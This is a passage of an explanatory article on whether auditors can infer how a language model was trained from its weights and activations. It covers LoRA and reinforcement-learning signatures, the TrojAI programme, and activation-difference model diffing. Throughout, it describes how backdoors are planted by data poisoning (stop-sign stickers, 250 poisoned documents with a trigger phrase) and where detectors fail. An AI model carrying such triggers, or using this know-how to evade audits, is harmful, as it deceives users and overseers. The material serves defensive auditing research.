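# Can auditors infer how a model was trained from its internal statistics alone?

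## What would it mean to infer a model's training from its internals?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from a very large set of numbers rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. During training, the developer sets these numbers by showing the network examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Someone who later obtains the network gets the numbers, but often no information about the examples. Inferring a model's training from its internals means working backwards from the numbers to some fact about the process that produced them. The auditor may be a regulator, a buyer or an independent researcher, but has no trustworthy account of what the developer did.

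### Weights, activations and the stages of training

The numbers that training sets are the weights. Each one is the strength of a connection between two nodes of the network, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it, and it stays the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from a particular input to its output. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the relation between the two for one layer as

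$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the list of activations arriving from the layer before (for the first layer, the input itself), $w_i$ is the layer's matrix of weights, $b_i$ is a list of offsets that the network also learns, and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. The weights sit in the file before anyone runs anything, so an auditor can take statistics of them straight away. Activations exist only once somebody has picked an input, and they depend on what the auditor thought to try.

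Developers train a large language model in stages, each starting from the weights that the previous stage produced. One unusually well documented case is *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), which released six models with their training data and intermediate versions. The weights of the largest take up 758 gigabytes. The team pretrained it from an untrained network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The team then trained it with the same objective on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with much longer documents. A model at the end of pretraining is usually called a base model, though people also use the term more loosely for whatever model a later fine-tuner started from.

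Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations, such as requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Safety training is defined more by its purpose than by its technique, and developers use both methods to make a model refuse harmful requests. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) describes instruction and safety fine-tuning as the steps that turn a pretrained model into a helpful and harmless assistant.

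Written as arithmetic, the finished weights are a running total:

$$W_{\text{final}} = W_{\text{start}} + \Delta_{\text{pretraining}} + \Delta_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \Delta_{\text{reinforcement}} + \dots$$

An auditor has a model's final weights, which are the sum of its starting weights and the changes made during training, and wants to recover those separate terms. Infinitely many sets of terms add up to the same total, so arithmetic alone can't recover them, and any inference has to rely on regularities in how training tends to move weights. Real training histories are also more complicated than a sum. The K2 Team trained five separate copies of their largest model by reinforcement learning, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, merged the five sets of weights into one in a few minutes, and then fine-tuned the result again.

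Many people fine-tune models with *LoRA* (2021), which freezes each original matrix $W_0$, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and adds their product $BA$ to $W_0$. The owner can keep $B$ and $A$ in a small separate file, called a LoRA adapter, or, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, store $W_0 + BA$ as a single matrix, which leaves no adapter file for an auditor to find.

### Five things an auditor may want to know

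"How was this model trained?" is really several questions, and an auditor can succeed at one while getting nowhere with the rest.

1. Did someone alter the model, and by what method? A bank that downloads a well-known model from a third party may want to know whether the file is the original, and if not, whether the change came from a LoRA adapter, full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a merge.
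2. What was the alteration for? It might have taught the model medicine or a new language. It might also have added safety training, or stripped it out.
3. Which model did this one come from? A company may say that it trained from scratch when it in fact started from a competitor's weights.
4. Which data did the model see? The question may concern a broad kind of data, or one novel or one patient's record.
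5. Does the model contain a backdoor?

Finding that an open model has been altered proves very little by itself, because altering open models is normal. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of a single open model, Llama-2 7B, available for download in July 2025. An auditor therefore usually needs to know the purpose of the alteration as well. The question of what data was used can be much finer-grained than the others, since it may concern one document among trillions of tokens.

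In the fifth question, a backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues built one into a classifier of American street signs by adding doctored pictures to the training data, in which stop signs carried a small sticker and were labelled as speed limit signs. The resulting network classified stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs, but its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point. A buyer who tested it only on clean pictures would therefore see nothing wrong. The behaviour also partly survived further training. After the researchers retrained a backdoored network on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

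Language models can carry backdoors too, and planting one takes very little data. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included 250 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally without it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. For a second experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, the researchers reported an attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works as its maker intended.

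Backdoors are the strongest reason to look inside a model, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behavior it sets off. Ordinary conversation with the model might at least help answer the other four questions.

### Four levels of access

Writers on auditing usually classify access using the categories in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). A black-box auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. A grey-box auditor sees some of the model's internals, while a white-box auditor sees all of them, including weights and activations, and can fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access means access to documents, code and training data. An auditor inferring training from internal statistics alone has white-box access but no outside-the-box access. But white-box auditors can be in very different positions, and a method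 that works for one can be useless to another, so it helps to divide the category further.

With *weights only*, the auditor has one file and nothing to compare it with. For each layer, the auditor can compute the mean and spread of the weights, their largest and smallest values, or the singular values of each matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each direction. But it is hard to know what values would be normal. Zhong and Raghunathan tested a version of their backdoor monitor that derived its directions from the fine-tuned weights alone. Its detection was perfect on some models and little better than chance on others.

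With the *weights plus a base model*, the auditor can subtract:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

The subtraction cancels everything the two models share and leaves only what fine-tuning changed. For any activations $a$ entering the layer, $\Delta W \cdot a$ is exactly the amount by which fine-tuning changed that layer's output. This comparison helps a great deal. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the American backdoor-detection programme TrojAI, found that detection became significantly easier when all the suspect models descended from one known source. But the auditor must already know the parent model and have access to it, so somebody must already have answered the third of the five questions.

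With the *weights plus a labelled collection* of similar models, the auditor knows how many other networks were trained and can train a meta-classifier, a classifier whose inputs are models, on their statistics. The difficulty is making the collection. TrojAI's evaluators produced 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, but the number available varied widely between rounds. In one round on small text-sentiment classifiers, the competing teams got 1,656 labelled models to learn from. In the two rounds on detecting backdoors in large language models, they got 12 and 11, partly because such models are expensive to train and partly because the organisers wanted methods that work with fewer examples.

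With the *weights plus chosen inputs*, the auditor can run the model and record its activations, or search for an input that causes strange behaviour. The choice of inputs brings in outside knowledge, sometimes a lot. Zhong and Raghunathan applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most, to a backdoored language model. The method cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it when the sample included 313 triggered prompts. It failed when the sample included 10, and an auditor who has never seen the trigger has no triggered prompts to start with.

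Only the first of these is "internal statistics alone" in the strict sense. A method may also need two levels at once, so they do not form a single ranking. For example, the monitor that Zhong and Raghunathan recommend takes its directions from the weight difference and then measures activations along them, so it requires both a base model and inputs. Each result from here on is labeled with the level or levels it depends on.

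### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each model a score, higher meaning more suspicious, and the auditor has to choose a cut-off above which to raise the alarm. The true-positive rate is the share of guilty models that the auditor then flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent models that the auditor flags along with them. Suppose a detector ranks ten models, four of which have backdoors, from most to least suspicious:

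| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

An auditor who flags the top two models catches two of the four backdoored models and flags no clean ones, for a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0%. Flagging the top four raises the true-positive rate to 75% but wrongly flags one of the six clean models, a false-positive rate of 17%. To catch all four backdoored models, the auditor must flag seven models, three of them clean, which raises the false-positive rate to 50%.

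AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, summarises performance across all possible cut-offs in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The backdoored models at ranks 1 and 2 each outrank all six clean models, the one at rank 4 outranks five, and the one at rank 7 outranks three. That is 20 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

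TrojAI first scored detectors on the probabilities they assigned, using cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Reese and colleagues report that teams then spent much of their effort adjusting the probabilities and clipping them away from 0 and 1. TrojAI later switched to AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, so teams no longer had a reason to make these adjustments.

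AUROC also leaves out the cut-off an auditor needs. A high AUROC means that a good cut-off may exist, but an auditor with a single suspect model and no others to rank it against can't tell from the score where it is. AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare backdoored models are. About half the models in TrojAI's test sets were backdoored. If only one model in a thousand had a backdoor, the 17% false-positive rate above would produce about 166 false alarms per thousand models, and the detector would find at most one real backdoor. For screening large numbers of models, the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate is usually more informative.

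### Why auditors lack the training records

Auditors would not need to infer how a model was trained if it came with reliable records, and a few models do. The K2 Team released 380 intermediate versions of their models and 21.6 terabytes of training data, so researchers can check their inferences against how the models were actually trained. But disclosure has generally declined. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded 13 companies on what they make public. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. Part of that fall may come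 from new grading criteria and newly added companies, although most of the previously graded companies also scored lower.

Auditors are worse off with the leading closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely if ever receive the training data or the model's internals, so an auditor can't compute statistics on the weights unless the developer agrees to share them. The methods best suit an investigator who has the weights but not the training data, an intermediate case that Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) mention in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*.

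IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, built its TrojAI programme around that case and announced it in 2019. IARPA's *TrojAI* page describes a fully developed AI system reaching its users. Its example is a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing, which an enemy has trained to treat anyone with a certain military patch as a civilian. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme concentrated on the finished model because organisations buy models from vendors or download them from public repositories, often with little or no view of the data and methods behind them. An attacker can download a popular model, fine-tune a backdoor into it, and upload it again under a similar name.

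## What traces does training leave in the weights?

### A single training step

Training leaves traces because each step adds to a layer's weights a scaled copy of the input that the layer was processing. Take the simplest kind of layer, which multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ to give $y = Wx$. Let $e$ be the error, a list with one entry per output that gives how fast the loss rises as that output rises. Since $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, a small increase in the weight $W_{ij}$ changes output $i$ by $x_j$ times as much, and therefore changes the loss by $e_i x_j$ times as much. Gradient descent moves every weight against this slope, in proportion to the learning rate $\eta$, a small number that the developer chooses:

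$$\Delta W = -\eta\, e\, x^{\top}$$

The product $e\,x^{\top}$ is an outer product, a table of every entry of $e$ multiplied by every entry of $x$. Suppose a classifier gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, and the second is correct. With the usual loss function the error is (0.5, −0.5). If the input is (1, 0, 2) and the learning rate is 0.1, then

$$\Delta W = -0.1\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.05&0&-0.10\\0.05&0&0.10\end{pmatrix}$$

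Both rows are multiples of (1, 0, 2), so the matrix has rank one and gives zero for any input at right angles to that vector. An auditor with this $\Delta W$ could read off the direction of the training input but not its length, because an input twice as long with half the learning rate gives the same matrix.

An auditor can compute $\Delta W$ only by subtracting the base model's weights from the final weights. Suppose the final weights are (0.75, −0.3, 0.3) in the first row and (0.15, 0.6, −0.6) in the second. The auditor can't recover (1, 0, 2) from these six numbers alone, because subtracting any rank-one matrix from them leaves a possible set of starting weights.

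Further steps blur the trace even for an auditor who has the base model. Let a second step have error (0.2, 0.4) and input (0, 1, 1). The total change is now

$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.05&-0.02&-0.12\\0.05&-0.04&0.06\end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank two. Its rows span a plane that contains both inputs, but also infinitely many other vectors, and the matrix gives no way to pick out the right two. After a third step with an input outside that plane, the two rows still span only a plane, and it need not contain any of the three inputs. Fine-tuning a language model usually takes hundreds or thousands of steps, each of which averages over many tokens. Most developers also use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. Adam's first step moves every weight with a non-zero slope by about the same distance, so in the example the change would point along (1, 0, 1) instead of (1,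 0, 2).

The sum of many training updates tends to preserve what the inputs had in common, because contributions along a shared direction can accumulate while one-off directions stay small. The difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning can therefore still carry information about the general content of the fine-tuning after thousands of steps.

Zhong and Raghunathan's results show that an auditor can detect far less without the weight difference. With it, their monitor caught every triggered prompt on all five backdoored language models. Without it, the monitor did so on only two. On another, it flagged just 6.7% of triggered prompts, compared with the 9.7% of ordinary prompts it flagged by mistake. They suspect that the model's random initial weights obscure the smaller change.

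### Different weights, same function

An auditor who has no base model to subtract can instead compare the audited model with others whose training history is known. Comparing their weights directly doesn't work, because networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function.

In a network with one hidden layer, $y = W_2\,\phi(W_1x)$, each hidden unit has one row of $W_1$ and one column of $W_2$. Swapping two rows of $W_1$ and the matching columns of $W_2$ changes the order of the weights in the file but none of the network's outputs. A hidden layer of 640 units has 640! such orderings, a number with more than 1,500 digits.

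Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have more symmetries, which Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, set out component by component. A transformer passes information between tokens through several attention heads that work side by side. The layer adds up their outputs, so the heads can trade places. Inside a head, a query matrix $W_q$ and a key matrix $W_k$ decide how strongly one token attends to another, and they affect the result only through the product $W_qW_k^{\top}$. For any invertible matrix $G$,

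$$(W_qG)(W_kG^{-\top})^{\top} = W_qGG^{-1}W_k^{\top} = W_qW_k^{\top}$$

Doubling every query weight in an attention head and halving every key weight changes nothing that the model does. More generally, the query weights can be multiplied by any invertible matrix $G$ if the key weights are transformed to cancel it. The same holds for the value and output matrices, which determine what information the head passes on. Other symmetries involve rescaling the normalisation layers or reordering the features that all the layers share, though the number of possible orderings is finite, whereas $G$ can vary continuously.

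These symmetries cause little trouble when an auditor subtracts the weights of a model's direct ancestor from the model's own, since fine-tuning normally leaves every unit in its place. They matter when the models being compared started from different random weights. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, point out that two networks with the same training settings may differ more, weight by weight, than two networks with different settings.

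One remedy is to discard the order of the units. The auditor can sort them by a fixed rule, as some backdoor detectors do, or compute features that reordering doesn't affect, such as the mean and percentiles of a layer's weights, or its singular values. These methods take little compute, but such summaries lose most of the information about which unit connects to which. The other remedy is to keep the connections and build a classifier whose output doesn't change when a symmetry is applied to the weights it takes as input.

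### Early predictions from weights

Two groups showed in February 2020 that a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples could learn a good deal from weights. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 tiny image classifiers on four datasets. Each classifier had 4,970 weights, and the researchers varied the optimiser, learning rate, starting weights and other settings. They then trained predictors to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on any image.

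One study predicted networks' accuracy from simple statistics of their weights. For each layer, it computed the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three percentiles, once for the connection weights and once for the offsets, which gave 56 numbers per network. For networks trained on one of the datasets, a predictor using these numbers reached an $R^2$ of 0.984, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Using the raw list of all 4,970 weights gave 0.970, so discarding their order slightly helped. Using only seven numbers for the whole network gave 0.914. The predictors could also rank networks trained on a dataset not used to train the predictors, and did fairly well at ranking much larger networks. Accuracy isn't a fact about training history, but the result established that crude statistics of the weights carry a strong signal.

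Eilertsen and colleagues trained 16,000 image classifiers with roughly 20,000 to 390,000 weights each, then trained meta-classifiers to recover the dataset, the optimiser, the type of starting weights and several other settings. Even a short run of consecutive weights from somewhere in the network was enough to recover much of this information. The type of starting weights left the most distinctive mark, which fits Zhong and Raghunathan's suspicion about noise. It may be among the easiest facts to recover, though auditors rarely care about it.

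Identifying a network's training data from its weights became harder as the number of candidates grew. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, used volunteers' home computers to train small networks to imitate simple machines, then tested whether classifiers could identify the machine from the weights. With five machines to choose from, the best classifiers were right essentially every time. With 100 randomly generated machines and larger networks, the best classifier reached 46%, compared with 1% for guessing. A random forest that had been perfect on the five machines scored 5%.

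All three studies used weights and created their own labelled collections of networks small enough to train by the thousand.

### Detecting fine-tuning without the base model

Wolanowsky and colleagues brought this approach to language models in October 2026, using a classifier designed around the symmetries. It turns each model into a graph, with a node for every unit and an edge for every weight that carries the weight's value. Edges without values connect nodes that have to be reordered together, such as the same feature in successive layers, and an extra node for each attention head groups that head's units. A graph neural network then repeatedly updates each node from the average of its neighbours. An average doesn't depend on order, so reordering the model's units cannot change the classifier's answer.

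The researchers built two versions. GMT-GL puts the products $W_qW_k^{\top}$ on the edges, which also removes the effect of $G$. They proved that if the attention matrices have full rank, two models produce the same GMT-GL graph exactly when a symmetry on their list turns one into the other. But the products are much larger than the matrices they replace. GMT-P keeps the original matrices and handles only reorderings, so its graphs are smaller and each edge stands for one weight.

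For the main experiment, the researchers trained 4,000 character-level language models with 3.8 to 5.1 million weights on a small file of Shakespeare. The models differed in number of heads, layer width, learning rate, length of training and random initialization. The researchers fine-tuned a random half of them on Wikipedia using rank-4 LoRA adapters, whose product $BA$ has rank at most four. In each fine-tuned model, they adapted a random subset of the matrices, about half on average, and then merged the adapters into the weights. Each base model appears only once, either fine-tuned or not, so the classifier could not compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The method therefore needs a model's weights and a labelled collection of other models, but not its base model.

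| Classifier | Fine-tuned or not: AUROC | Fine-tuned or not: accuracy | Which weights changed: AUROC | Corpus shares: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network on the list of weights | 0.624 | 0.50 | 0.561 | 0.195 |
| Network that treats the weights as an unordered set | 0.578 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.197 |
| Earlier graph network | 0.936 | 0.84 | 0.974 | 0.144 |
| GMT-P | 0.950 | 0.85 | 0.993 | 0.121 |
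| GMT-GL | 0.956 | 0.86 | not applicable | 0.119 |

The plain classifiers put every model in the same class, so they were right 50% of the time on a collection split evenly between two classes. Training the plain network on randomly rearranged copies of the models did not help. The graph networks did far better, mostly because they used a graph at all. Even the older design, which represents attention heads less faithfully, reached 0.936. Handling $G$ exactly added less than 0.01 to GMT-P's AUROC.

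In the second task, GMT-P had to identify which weights had changed, using only the fine-tuned models. It labelled 95% of weights correctly, which is impressive without the earlier values for comparison, but the task is a little easier than it sounds. A LoRA adapter changes nearly every entry of the matrix it is attached to, so in practice the classifier had to identify whole matrices, and it could compare each one with unchanged matrices in the same model.

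The third task was to predict the mix of text a model was trained on. Wolanowsky and colleagues trained 3,000 still smaller models, of about 90,000 to 150,000 weights, from scratch on mixtures of Shakespeare, Wikipedia and TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. They drew the proportions at random for each model and kept the total amount of text the same. The mean error in the table is the average gap between the true and predicted share of a corpus, so GMT-GL was off by an average of 12 percentage points. If proportions are drawn evenly from all possible mixtures, always answering "one third each" gives a mean error of 16/81, or 0.198. The plain classifiers had therefore learned almost nothing, while the best graph network's error was about 40% lower than that of the constant answer. Every graph network did worse without the tables that convert characters to activations and back,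 so part of the signal was in those tables.

On a subset of 500 models with identical architecture, the error of both GMT versions rose to about 0.165. *WARP* (2026) addresses the related problem of recovering the mixture of data used in a fine-tuning stage. It matches a model's weights against the footprints of individual datasets, and one version does this without a separate training set.

The fine-tuning result is the clearest evidence so far that fine-tuning can be detected from a single set of weights, but the experiment was narrow. Every fine-tuned model in the collection was first trained on Shakespeare and then given a rank-4 adapter trained on Wikipedia, and the test models were made the same way as the training models. The experiment does not show whether the classifier would detect full fine-tuning, another dataset or an adapter of a different size. Wolanowsky and colleagues describe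 their tasks as small-scale proxies for auditing. A 7-billion-weight model is more than a thousand times larger than any they tested, and nobody is likely to train 4,000 models of that size to build a similar collection.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning in large models

For large models, the evidence comes mostly from comparing a few models before and after fine-tuning. An auditor who has the base model can recognise a merged LoRA adapter from the weight difference, which is the product of two thin matrices and so cannot have a higher rank than the adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-16 adapter, at most 16 of the difference's 4,096 singular values are above zero, apart from small values caused by rounding when the owner saves the merged weights.

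Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA also leaves a trace in the fine-tuned matrix itself. Singular value decomposition pairs each singular value with a direction, called a singular vector. The singular vectors with the largest singular values were nearly unchanged after full fine-tuning, but after LoRA some of them resembled nothing in the original matrix. The researchers named these intruder dimensions.

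Formally, a singular vector $y_j$ of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \varepsilon$$

where the $x_i$ are all the singular vectors of the original matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a chosen threshold. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It may seem odd that a vector can be unlike every $x_i$ when together the $x_i$ span the whole space. But in 4,096 dimensions, a vector that leans equally on all of them has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. To count intruders, Shuttleworth and colleagues decompose both matrices, take the ten strongest directions of the fine-tuned one, check each against every original direction, and add up the intruders across the model's matrices.

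They applied this to RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, fine-tuned on six classification tasks, and to Llama models with 7 billion weights fine-tuned on code, mathematics or instructions. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruders among their top ten directions. Low-rank LoRA models did, and so did models trained with four variants of LoRA. In Llama-2 7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but at rank 2,048 on mathematics there were none and the model looked like a fully fine-tuned one, so an absence of intruders doesn't rule out LoRA. The number of intruders also grew with the amount of fine-tuning data, up to a point, and depended on the learning rate.

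Counting intruder dimensions requires the base model's original weight matrix, and an auditor who has that can more simply check the rank of the difference between it and the fine-tuned matrix. Intruder dimensions would be more useful if auditors could spot them without the base model, as strong directions that look out of place. Wolanowsky's graph networks may have detected such directions, since the fine-tuned models in that study all contained merged low-rank adapters. Shuttleworth and colleagues studied intruder dimensions to explain why fine-tuned models forget, and showed that shrinking them restored much of what the model had lost. They compared models whose training method they already knew, so they did not measure a detector's false-positive rate.

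### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seemed to have an even simpler signature, because it left most weights almost unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after that stage and found that between 68.5% and 96% of weights had changed by no more than 0.00001, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The pattern held for seven training algorithms, some of which learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers instead of from the model's own attempts, and for DeepSeek-R1-Zero after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The changed weights were scattered through nearly every matrix. In the four models for which the paper reports rank, the difference between the weights before and after training had over 99% of the maximum possible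 rank, unlike the low-rank change made by a LoRA adapter.

To count the weights that reinforcement learning left unchanged, an auditor needs more than the pretrained model. Most of these comparisons start from the model just before reinforcement learning, which had already been fine-tuned. An auditor with only the pretrained model would see the combined changes from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and since supervised fine-tuning changes most of the weights, few would remain unchanged.

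Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that the updates are sparse because the model trains on text close to what it would write anyway. Later work mostly attributes this sparsity to rounding. Developers usually release language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits, so a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost when the weight is stored. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that in each step of reinforcement learning about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient, but about 99% look unchanged after rounding. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At their learning rate of 0.000003, Adam typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so the change takes some 26 steps in the same direction.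 The high-precision copy of the weights used in training does record these small moves. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in a model of 30 billion weights, only 0.54% of the high-precision values stayed the same after an update. The optimiser also affects sparsity. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent leaves far more weights unchanged than Adam does.

If rounding hides small steps, unchanged weights may indicate a low learning rate, whatever the training method. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, looked up the learning rates used to train the models that Mukherjee and colleagues had compared. The median rate for supervised fine-tuning was ten times that of the other group. They then ran a controlled experiment in distillation, where a small model learns to match the output probabilities of a larger one. Some small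 models trained on their own text, as in reinforcement learning, and others on the larger model's text. At the lower of two learning rates, 85% to 90% of weights stayed within a millionth of their old value. At five times that rate, 52% to 60% did. The source of the text made little difference, and in every matched comparison the larger model's text left at least as many weights unchanged as the small model's own.

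This is strong evidence against Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation, though distillation isn't reinforcement learning. Learning rate can't explain everything either. Some of the supervised models in the original study were trained at lower learning rates than any that Piskorz and colleagues tried, yet nearly all of their weights changed, presumably because they trained for much longer than the 150 steps of the distillation runs. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) trained two models with each method, using the same amount of data and number of steps, and reinforcement learning still changed the weights much less. But an auditor could mistake a short round of supervised fine-tuning at a low learning rate for reinforcement learning.

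The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the definition of "unchanged". In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that a fixed tolerance misjudges bfloat16 weights, because the spacing between representable values grows with their size. They recounted with a relative tolerance and still found that reinforcement learning left more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6% to 18.8%). *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it had moved by more than 1% of the typical spread of weights in its matrix. By that standard, 200 steps of reinforcement learning changed none of the weights in a model with 14 billion of them.

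Zhu and colleagues think the sparsity is a surface effect of something deeper, and their measurements give auditors another possible signature. Reinforcement learning mostly avoided a matrix's strongest directions and left its singular values nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning rotated those directions and distorted the values. They also compared five models that different developers had trained from the same starting model, using different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two models changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The positions of the changed weights therefore reflect the starting model as well as the data. When Zhu and colleagues rotated the starting weights without changing the model's function, the overlap fell to the level expected by chance.

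These measurements, like the count of unchanged weights, require a copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning. The researchers also took them on models whose training method was public. A fair test of whether they can identify the training method would use unlabelled models, with the same learning rate and length of training for both methods.

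## Can an auditor tell what a model was fine-tuned on?

An auditor can know that a model was fine-tuned, and even by which method, without knowing what it was taught. The auditor has the best chance of finding out with access to the base model, because they can then run both models on the same text and compare them. Researchers call comparing a model before and after a training stage "model diffing". Most of the evidence on it comes from test models, often called "model organisms", which researchers have trained to have a known subject or quirk so that they can check the auditor's answer.

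### The Activation Difference Lens

If the fine-tuning data covers one narrow subject, traces of that subject appear even when the model processes unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect in a method called the Activation Difference Lens. An auditor needs the model's weights, the base model and some inputs, which can be arbitrary web text.

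The auditor runs both models on the same 10,000 texts and records the activations $h$ halfway through the network, for the first five tokens of each text. At each position $j$, the auditor subtracts one model's activations from the other's and averages over the texts $x_n$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\right)$$

The texts have no subject in common, so the average mostly keeps what fine-tuning changed regardless of the input.

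This gives five vectors, long lists of numbers that the auditor has to turn into words. A tool called Patchscope does this with a prompt made of repetitions ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") that ends in a question mark. The auditor replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the tokens the model then rates most likely tend to be related to the inserted vector. For a model that had learned false facts about cake baking from synthetic documents, these tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful".

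The auditor can also add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests, using the largest scale at which the answers stay coherent. This steering exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning, and the answers become more like the training data in subject and format. When the researchers asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had been fine-tuned to like cats included a "cozy cat coffee" in its answer.

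The cat model's training data contained only lists of numbers, which gave it the preference indirectly. The lens therefore showed what the model had learned, and an auditor who took the results as a description of the training files would have been wrong.

Finally, the researchers gave the word lists and steered answers to an investigating agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask both models a limited number of questions. The agent wrote a description of the fine-tuning, and another AI model graded it for accuracy from 1 to 5. The 33 test models were fine-tuned from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six played a guessing game in which they must not say a secret word, and one was the cat model.

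| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 means roughly that the agent named the broad objective, such as cake baking. Higher grades required details, such as the particular false facts, which the agent identified much less often. Chat-only agents did very well on the guessing-game models, whose replies openly revealed that they were playing the game, so most of the lens's advantage came from the other models. The gap was larger with a weaker agent. In a single run, 97% of its descriptions reached grade 2 with the lens, compared with 12% without it.

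The auditor doesn't need the exact model that fine-tuning started from. The researchers repeated the test for five false facts on two models, this time subtracting the original pretrained model instead of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference then also included all of the developer's chat training, but the agents did about as well as before.

### Why the traces are so easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its errors by making cake-related text more likely in every context, because the data contains no other subjects on which this would increase its errors. This fits how shared directions accumulate over many training steps.

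If this account is right, removing the lean should hurt the model on its fine-tuning data and help it on everything else. To test that, the researchers ran the two models side by side and replaced only the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the base model:

$$\tilde h = P h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

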